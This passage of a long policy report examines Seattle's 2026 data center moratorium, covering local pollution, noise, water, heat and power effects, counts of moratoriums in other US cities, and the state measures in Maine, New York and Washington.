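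The homes with the highest exposure were near busy roads, not data centers. Even these homes ranked in the lowest quarter of Washington communities for diesel particles. Air monitors in Quincy in 2018 recorded no violations of national standards for fine particles or nitrogen dioxide, a gas in diesel exhaust that irritates the lungs.

These results are reassuring but dated. The pollution analysis left out 107 of the 285 generators because Ecology approved them too late to include. The number has also grown since then. In 2020 Sabey had permits for 44 generators in Quincy. When it asked for 13 more in 2025, it already had 96, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Response to Comments* (2026).

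The Washington Department of Ecology's *Health Impact Assessment Review* (2025) estimated that those 13 would add less than one case of cancer per million people exposed over a lifetime, compared with about 42 per million from diesel exhaust already in the area. State rules allow each project to add up to 10 per million. In 2020 there was no limit on the combined risk of multiple projects. Five projects that each added 9 per million could all pass, although together they would more than double Quincy's current risk from diesel.

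The main short-term danger is a long power failure on a day with little wind, when hundreds of generators could start at once. Nitrogen dioxide could then reach levels that affect people with asthma. Power failures are rare in Quincy, where the local utility reported 99.9958% reliability, or about 22 minutes without power a year.

Quincy's emissions are low because the generators seldom run. If data centers in Seattle used their generators to make the cuts in peak demand that City Light now requires, the generators could run for many more hours, and the Quincy results wouldn't apply. Seattle also has more people living close to possible sites. Ecology advised Quincy's planners not to zone land for homes near data centers, but downtown Seattle already has homes throughout.

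Generator pollution therefore depends on how many engines a data center has, how clean they are, how long they run and who lives nearby. Larger data centers have more engines. According to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Data centers*, local clean air agencies regulate data centers outside the department's own regions. Seattle's local agency is the Puget Sound Clean Air Agency, so the city would have to coordinate with it on any limits on engines or testing hours. The city's zoning rules could control how close generators are to homes.

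### What neighbors notice in Tukwila

Tukwila's 18 data centers are in an industrial park near homes and across the street from a King County bus base. A South Seattle Emerald reporter who walked there in 2026 heard no hum and saw almost no sign of what the buildings were. DataBank's generators and pumps made conversation difficult inside their walled yard, but the noise outside the wall was minimal.

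That was one visit to one site on a quiet afternoon, and the reporter took no decibel readings. Fans are easier to hear at night, and all the generators in the park could run at once during a power failure. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* mentions a review that found higher noise levels around data centers in Northern Virginia, which has far more of them.

A data center's noise depends on its cooling equipment, the walls around that equipment and the distance to homes, so a limit on noise at the property line would address it better than a limit on electrical capacity. A well-enclosed 30 MVA data center could be quieter for its neighbors than a 10 MVA site with fans on an open roof.

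Tukwila's gains are less clear because the city does not appear to have published how much tax its 18 data centers pay or how many people they employ. At Quincy's average of about 30 jobs each, they would employ around 540 people, but Tukwila's sites are smaller, so the real number could be well below that.

All of City Light's customers share the electrical burden, not just Tukwila. At full capacity, the 17 data centers that report their size would use about 7–10% of the utility's average load. City Light spokesperson Julie Moore told South Seattle Emerald that existing data centers "tend to be small" and had joined the system gradually over many years. The utility had more power to spare when they arrived.

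### Water use by type of cooling

DataBank told South Seattle Emerald that its Tukwila site uses about 50,000 gallons of water a year, all of it for things like sinks and toilets. Its cooling system is a closed loop that has circulated the same water since 2000. The company said this is half what an average family of four uses, which is about right if a family uses 300 gallons a day. Burkhard Englert, the Seattle University computer scientist, found the figure consistent with a well-built closed loop but warned that the company's framing was self-interested.

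Centeris, in Puyallup, cools with outside air and adds water only on hot days. It told the state workgroup that its water use was relatively low but did not say how many gallons it used. By contrast, Sabey has permits for 280 evaporative cooling units at its Quincy campus. Their water use does not appear to be public. The workgroup recommended that data centers report their total and peak daily use to the state.

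Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, and evaporating one gallon of water removes about 2.5 kWh of it. A data center running at 19 MW, about the moratorium's threshold, produces 456,000 kWh of heat a day. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 182,000 gallons a day, roughly what 600 families use, compared with about 137 gallons a day at DataBank's site. This is a rough estimate, because real evaporative systems need less water on cool days, when outside air removes some of the heat, but also have to flush out some water to prevent mineral buildup.

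A data center's direct water use depends mostly on its type of cooling, and then on its size. A large closed-loop site can use less water than a small evaporative one, so Seattle could limit water use more effectively by setting a standard for cooling systems than by capping capacity.

But no cooling system can avoid hydropower's effect on rivers. The state workgroup found that more electricity demand from data centers puts more pressure on dams during critical periods, which probably works against efforts by tribes and the state to restore fish. This effect depends on how much electricity a data center uses and how that electricity is generated. Closed-loop cooling could make it slightly worse because it often needs more power. Limits on electricity use may matter more than limits on water use for the treaty rights that Councilmember Juarez raised.

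### Waste heat at the Westin Building

Data centers in the 34-story Westin Building help warm Amazon's offices across the street. GeekWire describes the connecting pipes as part of a district energy system that involves Clise Properties, a local landowner. The Westin Building is probably the downtown site that Councilmember Kettle praised for heating about half a dozen buildings.

Heat reuse is appealing because the electricity that runs the servers also helps heat a building. Water from a data center is usually only warm, so heat pumps have to raise its temperature before it can heat an office. The building also needs to be nearby, because long pipes are expensive and lose heat. Offices need little heating in summer, when the data center still produces just as much heat. GeekWire doesn't report how much of the Westin Building's heat Amazon uses, so it is unclear how much energy the system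 saves.

The rest of the heat goes into the outside air. If the SoDo project drew 80 MW, roughly the highest draw consistent with published figures, it would release about 4,300 watts per square meter of its 4.6-acre site. That is more than four times the strength of direct midday sun in summer, and it would continue all night. Fans and wind would carry much of the heat away, so that figure doesn't show how much warmer nearby streets would get. To find out, the city would need temperature readings around existing data centers.

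Larger data centers produce more heat, but it can only be used if buildings nearby need it. Downtown is the best place in Seattle for reuse. Digital Realty's planned building at 301 Virginia Street, also on Clise's land, could be a good candidate to join the system. A project in SoDo would be surrounded mainly by warehouses, which usually need less heat. The city could require new data centers to connect where customers are nearby, but a citywide requirement would force some to build pipes that serve no one.

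### The figures in the mayor's statement

When the Seattle Mayor's Office endorsed a moratorium on 1 May, it listed several national figures on the harm from data centers, taken from a policy guide by AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry. The office's statement doesn't cite the studies behind the health and water figures, so those figures are best treated as unconfirmed.

Projections suggest that air pollution from data centers could cause 600,000 additional asthma cases a year in the United States by 2030, along with 1,300 premature deaths. The asthma figure probably refers to episodes of symptoms, because 600,000 new diagnoses a year would be an enormous number for one industry. It may also include cases caused by pollution from the power plants that supply data centers. That would make it a poor guide to Seattle, which gets most of its electricity from dams and where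 data centers pollute the air mainly through their backup generators.

News From The States' *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from data center pollution* (2026) describes a September report in which former Environmental Protection Agency staff raise similar concerns. They also see a breakdown in federal oversight. If they are right, state and local permits matter more than before.

The mayor's office also stated that a single data center can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people. At 100 gallons per person, that is 5 million gallons a day. A very large site with evaporative cooling could use that much, since a developer in Georgia asked for 6 million. But the comparison is misleading for data centers in general, because 5 million gallons is about 36,000 times what DataBank reports using per day in Tukwila.

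According to the statement, which cites the Center for Biological Diversity, data centers are expected to triple their emissions by 2035 and reach 10% of what the US economy could emit under its climate target. These figures assume that data centers run mainly on gas and coal. City Light's power is much cleaner, and state law requires Washington's electricity supply to be carbon-neutral by 2030.

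Nearby dams don't guarantee that a data center runs on clean power. Data centers used 37% of the Grant County utility's average load in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Grant County Data Centers Used 37% of Utility Load in 2025* (2026). City of Linn Valley's *What other communities have experienced*, which draws on ProPublica and The Seattle Times, reports that data center demand had pushed the county away from hydropower and toward gas. City Light could face the same problem, because the output of its dams is already fully committed. A new data center's emissions would depend on what power the utility bought to supply it, so the city could address them by requiring developers to pay for new clean power.

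## Data center pauses in other US cities

When Seattle voted in June 2026, dozens of American cities and counties had already paused data centers. Denver and Minneapolis had acted about three weeks earlier, and Charlotte, which has more people than Seattle, began its moratorium the day before the vote. By October, nearly 500 cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban.

### Counting the pauses

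In May 2026 a tracker run by Interconnected Capital, a technology hedge fund, listed 69 places, of which 54 were blocking new data centers, four of them permanently. The other 15 had only proposed or discussed a ban or had let one expire. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* incorrectly stated in its headline that all 69 were blocking new data centers. Shortly before Seattle's vote, the Miami Herald put the tracker's total at more than 60 active moratoriums.

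Other counts are much higher. Three weeks after Seattle's vote, Chang (2026) reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, most of them from 2026, in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*. On 7 October, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) put the number of towns, cities and counties with pauses at nearly 500.

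The highest count is 632, from GatherGov, a company that searches the agendas and minutes of more than 9,000 cities and counties. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) reported it on 10 September, four weeks before the lower figure of nearly 500 appeared. Either the two counts use different definitions or one of them is wrong.

The National League of Cities found only 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That list is incomplete, because a Georgia Tech tracker had listed almost 40 moratoriums in Georgia alone. Small towns probably make many of these decisions at meetings that no reporter attends.

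The country has about 39,000 counties, cities and towns, so 500 is just over 1% of them. But by August most states had at least one pause (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and late October (Ortiz 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*).

### How much construction opponents have stopped

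Estimates of the projects that local opposition has stopped also vary. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. Two counts for the third quarter include only cancellations. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports one by the research firm Relae, and Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the other.

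| Quarter of 2026 | Who counted | Projects | Planned investment | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Second | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Third | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |
| Third | Heatmap | Not given | $130 billion | Canceled |

Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and Heatmap considers even its own figures too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must mean $271 billion.

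Moratoriums and other bans caused only some of these cancellations. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

A developer would have spread the cost of a canceled project over several years, and may build it somewhere else. Some of the canceled projects were probably speculative. The sums for canceled projects therefore look larger than they should beside the $800 billion or more that, according to Heatmap, the biggest technology companies will spend on data centers and AI this year. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that construction has kept growing despite the cancellations and moratoriums.

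### Denver

On 23 February 2026, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston announced plans for a data center moratorium. The city had one permitted data center under construction at the time, according to The Denver Gazette (2026). The colocation company CoreSite was building the facility, called DE3, on the site of a former concrete plant in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood.

Denver's city council unanimously approved a one-year moratorium on 18 May, according to Mile High CRE's *City Council Enacts Moratorium on Data Center Development*. It stops the city from accepting, processing or approving zoning permits and site plans for data centers. *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes exemptions for telecommunications facilities and for projects that already had permits, but no size threshold, so Denver's moratorium probably covers small data centers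 that Seattle would allow.

According to *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* (Bhakta, 2026), CoreSite can finish DE3 but can't add two more buildings it had planned for the same campus. Seattle's allowance for existing sites wouldn't have helped CoreSite either, because DE3 was not yet operating.

Johnston gave developers 12 weeks' notice, twice as long as Seattle's council did. But applying early helped developers less in Denver, because the exemption covers projects that already have permits, not those still waiting for them.

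Denver is drafting rules on energy, water, noise and location but does not appear to have adopted them yet. The council also called for a broad public engagement process. Denver's moratorium is due to end around May 2027, a few weeks before Seattle's.

### Minneapolis

The vote was much closer in Minneapolis. On 21 May, council members Aurin Chowdhury and Jason Chavez introduced a moratorium that would have applied citywide for a year. A zoning moratorium in Minneapolis takes effect as soon as the council introduces it, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Ward 11 Scorecard 2026 05 21* (2026), so the first vote mattered more than usual.

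The Minneapolis City Council voted 8–5 for a weaker version, a six-month pause that exempted downtown data centers with less than 350,000 square feet of new or expanded space. Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted against it, argued that it signaled to businesses that the city was closed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council imposes six-month halt on data centers*, 2026). Some people hoped that data centers could fill empty space downtown. Aisha Chughtai accepted the compromise but called that hope shortsighted (Daily Planet DC, 2026).

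Daily Planet DC also described the moratorium as covering only facilities larger than 350,000 square feet. That was true downtown, but the moratorium also covered smaller facilities elsewhere in the city.

Under its downtown exemption, Minneapolis would have let a developer apply to build a 350,000-square-foot data center, while Seattle would not. At 150 watts per square foot, less than half the density estimated for 301 Virginia Street in Seattle, that data center would draw about 52 MW. A limit on floor area is easy to check from a building's plans, but it is a poor way to limit electricity use.

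After a public hearing in June, the Minneapolis City Council voted 7–5 to keep the moratorium until November, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* (2026). In August, Mayor Jacob Frey's administration proposed permanent rules that would have opened all of downtown to data centers. *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis* (2026), a newsletter opposed to the plan, warned that under those rules the council could not reject a project solely because residents objected.

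The council adopted its own zoning rules on 12 November, and Frey vetoed them. On 20 November the council failed to override the veto, which would have taken nine of its 13 votes. It sent a new ordinance to the planning commission the same day. In its guide to the new rules, the City of Minneapolis lists a hearing on 14 December and a council vote expected on 17 December.

Minneapolis's six-month moratorium, counted from 21 May, would have ended on 21 November. Unless the council extended it, the city has probably had neither a pause nor permanent rules since then. Seattle could face the same gap if its council passed zoning rules shortly before 11 June 2027 and the mayor vetoed them. The work plan calls for a vote in March, which would leave time for a second attempt or a renewal of the moratorium.

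### Was Seattle the largest city to act?

CoStar reported after the June vote that Seattle would become the biggest city to ban data center development. Seattle had about 737,000 people in the 2020 census, slightly more than Denver and far more than Minneapolis, the two cities CoStar named for comparison.

Charlotte, North Carolina, acted before Seattle. Its council voted unanimously for a 150-day data center moratorium that began on 8 June, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Charlotte had about 875,000 residents, about a fifth more than Seattle.

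Indianapolis is larger still, with about 888,000 people. GeekWire listed Indianapolis and Baltimore among the cities that had already halted data centers, but did not give the terms of either halt. It is unclear whether Indianapolis had passed a binding moratorium or only a resolution calling for one. Either way, Charlotte's moratorium disproves CoStar's claim.

Seattle's moratorium lasts a year and Charlotte's only five months, so Seattle was probably the largest city to adopt a yearlong moratorium, unless Indianapolis had already done so. GeekWire's own description of Seattle as "among the largest" is safer.

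San Antonio, which has about twice as many people as Seattle, has also discussed a moratorium. Adopting one would take about three months under Texas law, according to the City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction*. The moratorium could last 90 days at first, with an extension up to 180 days. Developers could file applications during the three months before it began, a problem that Washington's emergency procedure helps cities avoid.

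### Federal Way, Burien and Monterey Park

Federal Way, a city of about 100,000 people south of Seattle, adopted a 12-month moratorium on 7 July. No company had applied to build a data center there, but residents worried that a warehouse of more than a million square feet planned at the Wild Waves theme park would become one. Council President Susan Honda said she and two colleagues had asked the park's owner, Jeff Stock, whether it would, and he replied, "Absolutely not."

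The plans supported Stock, since they showed loading docks on two sides of the building. The council still passed the moratorium unanimously, as Josie (2026) reported in *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers*. The city's code had no rules for data centers, and another landowner might build three warehouses on the former Weyerhaeuser campus. The council added the moratorium to its agenda at the start of the meeting, so developers had no chance to file first.

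Josie also listed Burien among the Washington cities with similar moratoriums but didn't describe the terms of Burien's. Burien's decision matters more to City Light than Federal Way's because City Light serves part of Burien but not Federal Way. Burien also includes part of Boulevard Park, where one of the companies in April had considered building.

Voters in Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people near Los Angeles, went further than any of these cities by overwhelmingly approving a permanent ban on 2 June. CoStar reported that this was believed to be the first successful ballot initiative of its kind in the country. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) described organizers who hoped other cities would copy it. California cities usually need another public vote to undo a law that voters have approved, whereas a moratorium can lapse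 without any action by the council.

| City | People in 2020 | Date in 2026 | Length | What it blocks | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis | 888,000 | By 9 June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Charlotte | 875,000 | 8 June | 150 days | New data centers | Due to end about 5 November; outcome unclear |
| Seattle | 737,000 | 11 June | One year | New data centers above 20 MVA | In force |
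| Denver | 716,000 | 18 May | One year | New data centers, except telecommunications facilities | In force |
| Baltimore | 586,000 | By 9 June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Minneapolis | 430,000 | 21 May | Six months | New or expanded data centers, except those under 350,000 square feet downtown | Probably expired |
| Federal Way | 101,000 | 7 July | One year | New data centers | In force |
| Monterey Park | 61,000 | 2 June | Permanent | New data centers | In force |
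| Burien | 52,000 | By 8 July | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### How other cities define a large data center

Eagan, a suburb of Minneapolis and St. Paul, has a size threshold similar to Seattle's. It paused data centers that use more than 20 MW, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved*. Eagan's moratorium, which lasts until 17 February 2027, also covers data centers of any size within 500 feet of a residential zone. In Seattle, developers can still apply to build small data centers near homes.

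A draft ordinance from Savannah, Georgia, addresses several problems that Seattle's ordinance left open. The City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) was on the agenda for the 27 August council meeting, but it is unclear whether the council passed it. The draft sets a threshold of 10 MW, and officials would measure capacity by the electrical load in a project's design documents or its application for power, which makes it easier to decide whether spare equipment counts.

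Savannah's draft would also prevent developers from splitting a large project into smaller ones. The city would add together the capacity of data centers that share an owner, share equipment such as a substation, or stand within 1,000 feet of each other. Requiring only one of these probably goes too far, because two unrelated companies with 6 MW sites 900 feet apart would count as a single 12 MW data center. In downtown Seattle, such a rule would combine many of the small sites around the Westin Building.

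The draft bans converting any warehouse or industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center, however little power it would use. This protects space for employers, and losing such space was one of the concerns about SoDo. Seattle's moratorium would allow such a conversion as long as the data center stayed at or below 20 MVA.

Savannah would also freeze applications that developers had already filed. The applications would keep their filing dates, but the city would not review them until the moratorium ended. A similar clause in Seattle would have delayed 301 Virginia Street and the SoDo project, but Washington's vesting rule probably wouldn't have allowed it.

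Most of the cities whose moratorium terms are known let data centers with permits go ahead and ordered studies of electricity, water, noise and location. They differ most on expansion. Denver's moratorium stopped CoreSite from adding to a campus under construction, and Savannah's draft would let a small data center grow only if it stayed below 10 MW. Seattle allows each operating site another 20 MVA, which is unusually generous.

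### How the pauses have ended

Many of the moratoriums are still running, so there are few results to compare. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*. A year later, Route Fifty listed it among three places with permanent bans, along with Monterey Park and Marshall County, Indiana. Some Seattle activists hope their city's pause will also lead to a permanent ban.

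In June, DeKalb County, near Atlanta, extended its moratorium until 30 September. The moratorium in Reno, Nevada, lasts until 31 August 2027 or until the city adopts adequate rules, according to the City of Reno's *Data Center Text Amendment and Moratorium*. Seattle's council can also end its moratorium early, but only by passing another ordinance.

Few local governments have rejected a proposed moratorium. Route Fifty listed failed attempts in Cheyenne, Wyoming; Gardner, Kansas; and "Pulaski County, Alaska", which is almost certainly a mistake for Pulaski County, Arkansas, since Alaska has no counties.

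The city council of Aurora, a large suburb of Denver, rejected a data center moratorium on 26 October while residents called out "shame" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). On 23 November, it passed one that lasts through September 2027 (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*). The November elections fell between the two votes, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the angry residents.

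Cities are still starting new moratoriums. In November, Salt Lake City adopted a 180-day moratorium after a developer proposed a data center on the city's west side, KSL's *Salt Lake City passes 6-month pause on data centers, seeks future adjustments* reported.

*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives several examples of places that paused data centers before anyone proposed one there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring city. Independence County, Arkansas, paused data centers until 2031 because of its limited water supply. The county's pause of about five years looks more like a ban than a delay to write zoning rules.

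Other cities set conditions on data centers without a pause. Anchorage restricted data centers to commercial and industrial zones and required developers to show that utilities had enough capacity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for one proposed project, along with targets for hiring and wages. These conditions may be better models for Seattle's permanent rules than most of the moratoriums, which have not yet led to permanent rules.

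Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause is useful only if officials spend it collecting data, requiring companies to be more open and talking with residents. Seattle has done better than many places by that measure because it assigned most of the studies to departments and set deadlines, but the water report is missing despite the schedule.

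### The November ballot measures

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November, voters in cities, towns and counties chose the more restrictive option on 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centers. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

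These results are strong evidence of opposition in the places that voted, but those places weren't typical of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and Washington had none. Opponents are also more likely to collect signatures for a vote where they expect to win. Nine of the measures were non-binding.

Wilmington, Ohio, asked voters to rezone four areas of residential land for data centers, and they rejected all four proposals. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centers to the approved uses for one area of land.

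Some voters chose conditions instead of a ban. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A data center of the average size proposed in Seattle in April would have needed such a vote. Perry, Ohio, will require hyperscale developers that seek certain tax incentives to provide financial guarantees, which could protect the community if a project fails.

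Voters will decide three more measures in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, which would prohibit data centers.

### Could developers sue?

A developer could argue that a moratorium is a taking, meaning a restriction so severe that the government must compensate the landowner. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking, but suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year.

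Seattle's 365-day moratorium does not exceed that threshold, but a six-month renewal would. A takings claim would still be difficult, because landowners could build a warehouse, an office or a smaller data center during the moratorium.

Savannah's lawyers clearly drafted its moratorium with a lawsuit in mind. The draft offers an exception to owners who would otherwise lose all economic use of their land and who meet several other conditions. If a court suspended the moratorium, the suspension wouldn't count toward its 155 days, so a developer couldn't use a lawsuit to wait for it to expire.

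The draft also limits the moratorium to 215 days, including one extension. This makes it easier to defend as temporary than Seattle's, which the council can renew without a fixed limit.

### What is different about Seattle

Seattle owns its electric utility, but Denver and Minneapolis get their power from Xcel Energy, and Charlotte from Duke Energy. State regulators approve both companies' rates. Those cities can refuse a building permit, but their councils can't charge a data center more for electricity or make it wait in a queue. Savannah's draft states that it doesn't regulate electric power, partly to avoid a conflict with Georgia's utility regulators.

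Seattle can both pause large data centers and set their electricity rates. Other cities may need a moratorium to protect residents from higher bills because they have no other direct way to do so, while Seattle has had separate rates for large data centers since July. Seattle City Light's customers are also more exposed to losses because the utility has no shareholders to absorb them.

The city also has an unusually large cloud industry but few of that industry's data centers. Councilmember Kettle pointed out at the June meeting that Amazon's data centers in the region are mostly in Oregon and Microsoft's Washington sites are in Quincy. Google, Oracle and Meta also have engineering offices in the Seattle area. The moratorium directly affects developers that might build in the city, but the technology companies that employ its engineers can still build elsewhere.

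This meant that Seattle gave up little by adopting the moratorium, but it also means that one of the region's main industries depends on other communities accepting large data centers, which Seattle has refused for now. A market expert quoted by S&P Global warned that broad moratoriums can push projects toward places with more predictable rules. Projects can move only while such places remain, and Hillsboro, a technology center outside Portland, has already become the first community in Oregon to approve a moratorium.

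## Statewide bans and rules: Maine and Washington

Seattle's moratorium applies only within the city, so a developer can still build a large data center in a nearby city, where it may draw on the same regional power grid and water supply. A state law could cover all of these cities. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor ordered a narrower pause in July, and Washington's governor now wants statewide rules without a pause.

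### Have developers left Seattle for nearby cities?

Seattle campaigners already feared in April that data centers blocked in the city would move to the surrounding county, according to Capacity's *Seattle eyes data centre ban as US cities push back* (2026).

It is unclear whether any project has moved since June. The developer of the remaining Tukwila proposal chose that site before anyone proposed a ban, so it isn't evidence of a move. Moves are also hard to detect because developers often study several sites at once. A company that gives up on SoDo and builds in a suburb may have preferred the suburb anyway, and nondisclosure agreements can hide the sites it rejected.

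Moving a project from SoDo to Tukwila would change which neighbors hear its fans and which city taxes it, but the project would still face City Light's terms and power shortage. In a suburb with another utility, the developer would avoid City Light's terms, but that utility would probably compete with City Light for wholesale power and transmission. Only a move out of the Northwest would clearly relieve the region's grid.

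### Maine's vetoed moratorium

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have stopped the state and its towns from issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for about 18 months, until 1 November 2027. A 13-member council would have studied where data centers should go and reported by 1 February 2027.

Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, said people across Maine had asked for a pause on projects that could affect electricity customers, the grid and the environment. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, replied that a pause would "send a signal that Maine is closed for business". Nearly every Democratic legislator supported the bill, but the vote was well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

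Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 24 April. In her veto letter (Maine Governor's Office, 2026), Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill would block a $550 million data center in Jay, a town whose paper mill had closed in 2023. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base. Mills expected the data center to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developer's figures were higher, at up to 1,000 and 150, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

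Mills had asked legislators to exempt the Jay project, but they refused. An exemption might have removed much of the bill's immediate effect, since Maine had only nine data centers and developers were mostly exploring smaller projects. But legislators could have avoided singling out Jay, which had several permits by then, by exempting every project that already had certain permits, as a proposed Georgia bill did. Seattle avoided this dispute because Washington's vesting rule automatically protects early applicants.

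The veto letter also cited support from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. O'Connor (2026), in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*, reported on emails showing that the developer had solicited local letters to help Mills justify the veto. The letter writers may have been sincere, since the town had worked on the project for two years, but the developer's solicitation makes their letters weaker evidence of local opinion.

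The legislature failed to override the veto on 29 April. The same day, Mills signed an executive order creating a 15-member advisory council, whose recommendations are due by 29 January 2027, according to the Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. She had also signed LD 713, which bars data centers from the state's business development tax incentives.

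Maine got the study and lost a tax break, but did not get the pause. In early December, a state panel recommended rules that would remove several more incentives developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). Voters in eight Maine towns approved data center bans on 3 November, including a permanent one in North Berwick (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*).

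### New York's narrower pause

New York became the first state with a statewide data center pause on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order covers data centers able to use 50 MW or more, but only if they need discretionary environmental permits from the state, which officials can choose to refuse. Local governments can keep issuing their own permits, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). A large data center that needs no discretionary state permit can therefore still go ahead.

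The order exempts data centers used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. It also exempts projects whose applications the state had already declared complete, so a developer who filed on 13 July might not have qualified. Washington's vesting rule goes by the filing date instead.

New York's executive order pausing data centers has no fixed end date, although Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) described a pause of up to one year. The order lasts until the state finishes a study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year.

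New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. The bill would pause state permits for one year for data centers above 20 MW and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. It had still not reached Governor Hochul when supporters rallied for it on 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

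| Measure | Size covered | Length | What it pauses | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's LD 307 | 20 MW or more | Until 1 November 2027 | State and local permits | Vetoed |
| New York's executive order | 50 MW or more | Until a state study is finished | Some state environmental permits | In force |
| New York's bill | Above 20 MW | One year | State permits | Unsigned |
| Washington advocates' proposal | Any size | Three years | All new data center construction | Not adopted |

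Texas may have gone further than New York in practice. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that the state halted new data center grid connections until an audit involving ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. A developer with a building permit still needs power, so a halt like this could stop more projects than a permit moratorium. The Texas halt resembles City Light's queue, but on a much larger scale.

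### Why Washington's bill failed

House Bill 2515, sponsored by Representative Beth Doglio, an Olympia Democrat, was the source of Seattle's 20 MW threshold. It would have required large data centers to pay their own grid costs, cut their electricity use when supplies ran short, and publish sustainability reports, but it was not a moratorium. The bill died in the Senate in March 2026 after intense lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft, Sundberg reported.

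By contrast, both companies were silent at Seattle's June vote. Neither has a data center in Seattle, but Microsoft has two campuses in Quincy, so statewide rules would cost it much more than Seattle's moratorium. The Data Center Coalition, which represents both companies, argued that the bill would make Washington less competitive.

The bill's failure also pressured local governments to act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Kim's report on the five Seattle proposals appeared within weeks, and the state could not pass a replacement law until its 2027 session.

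### The state's tax breaks

Washington has subsidized data centers since 2010, when legislators waived sales tax on servers and their installation in rural counties. In 2022 they extended the exemption to King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, which include Seattle and most of its suburbs. A developer in Seattle's SoDo neighborhood could then have received the exemption, like one in rural Quincy, if it met the program's conditions. Data centers in the three newly added counties saved $42.4 million over three years, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*.

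In April 2026, Governor Ferguson signed a repeal of the tax exemption for replacing servers and refurbishing existing data centers. Sundberg put the state's savings at around $50 million a year, while Robinson reported that the governor's office projected $60 million. The exemption for new data centers remains, but Ferguson now wants to end it too. The Washington Governor's Office projects in *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (2026) that doing so would raise more than $25 million a year.

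Front and Centered, an environmental justice group, found that data centers reported almost $200 million in tax breaks in 2025, more than double the combined savings from the two repeals. The governor's office did not answer Sundberg's question about the difference.

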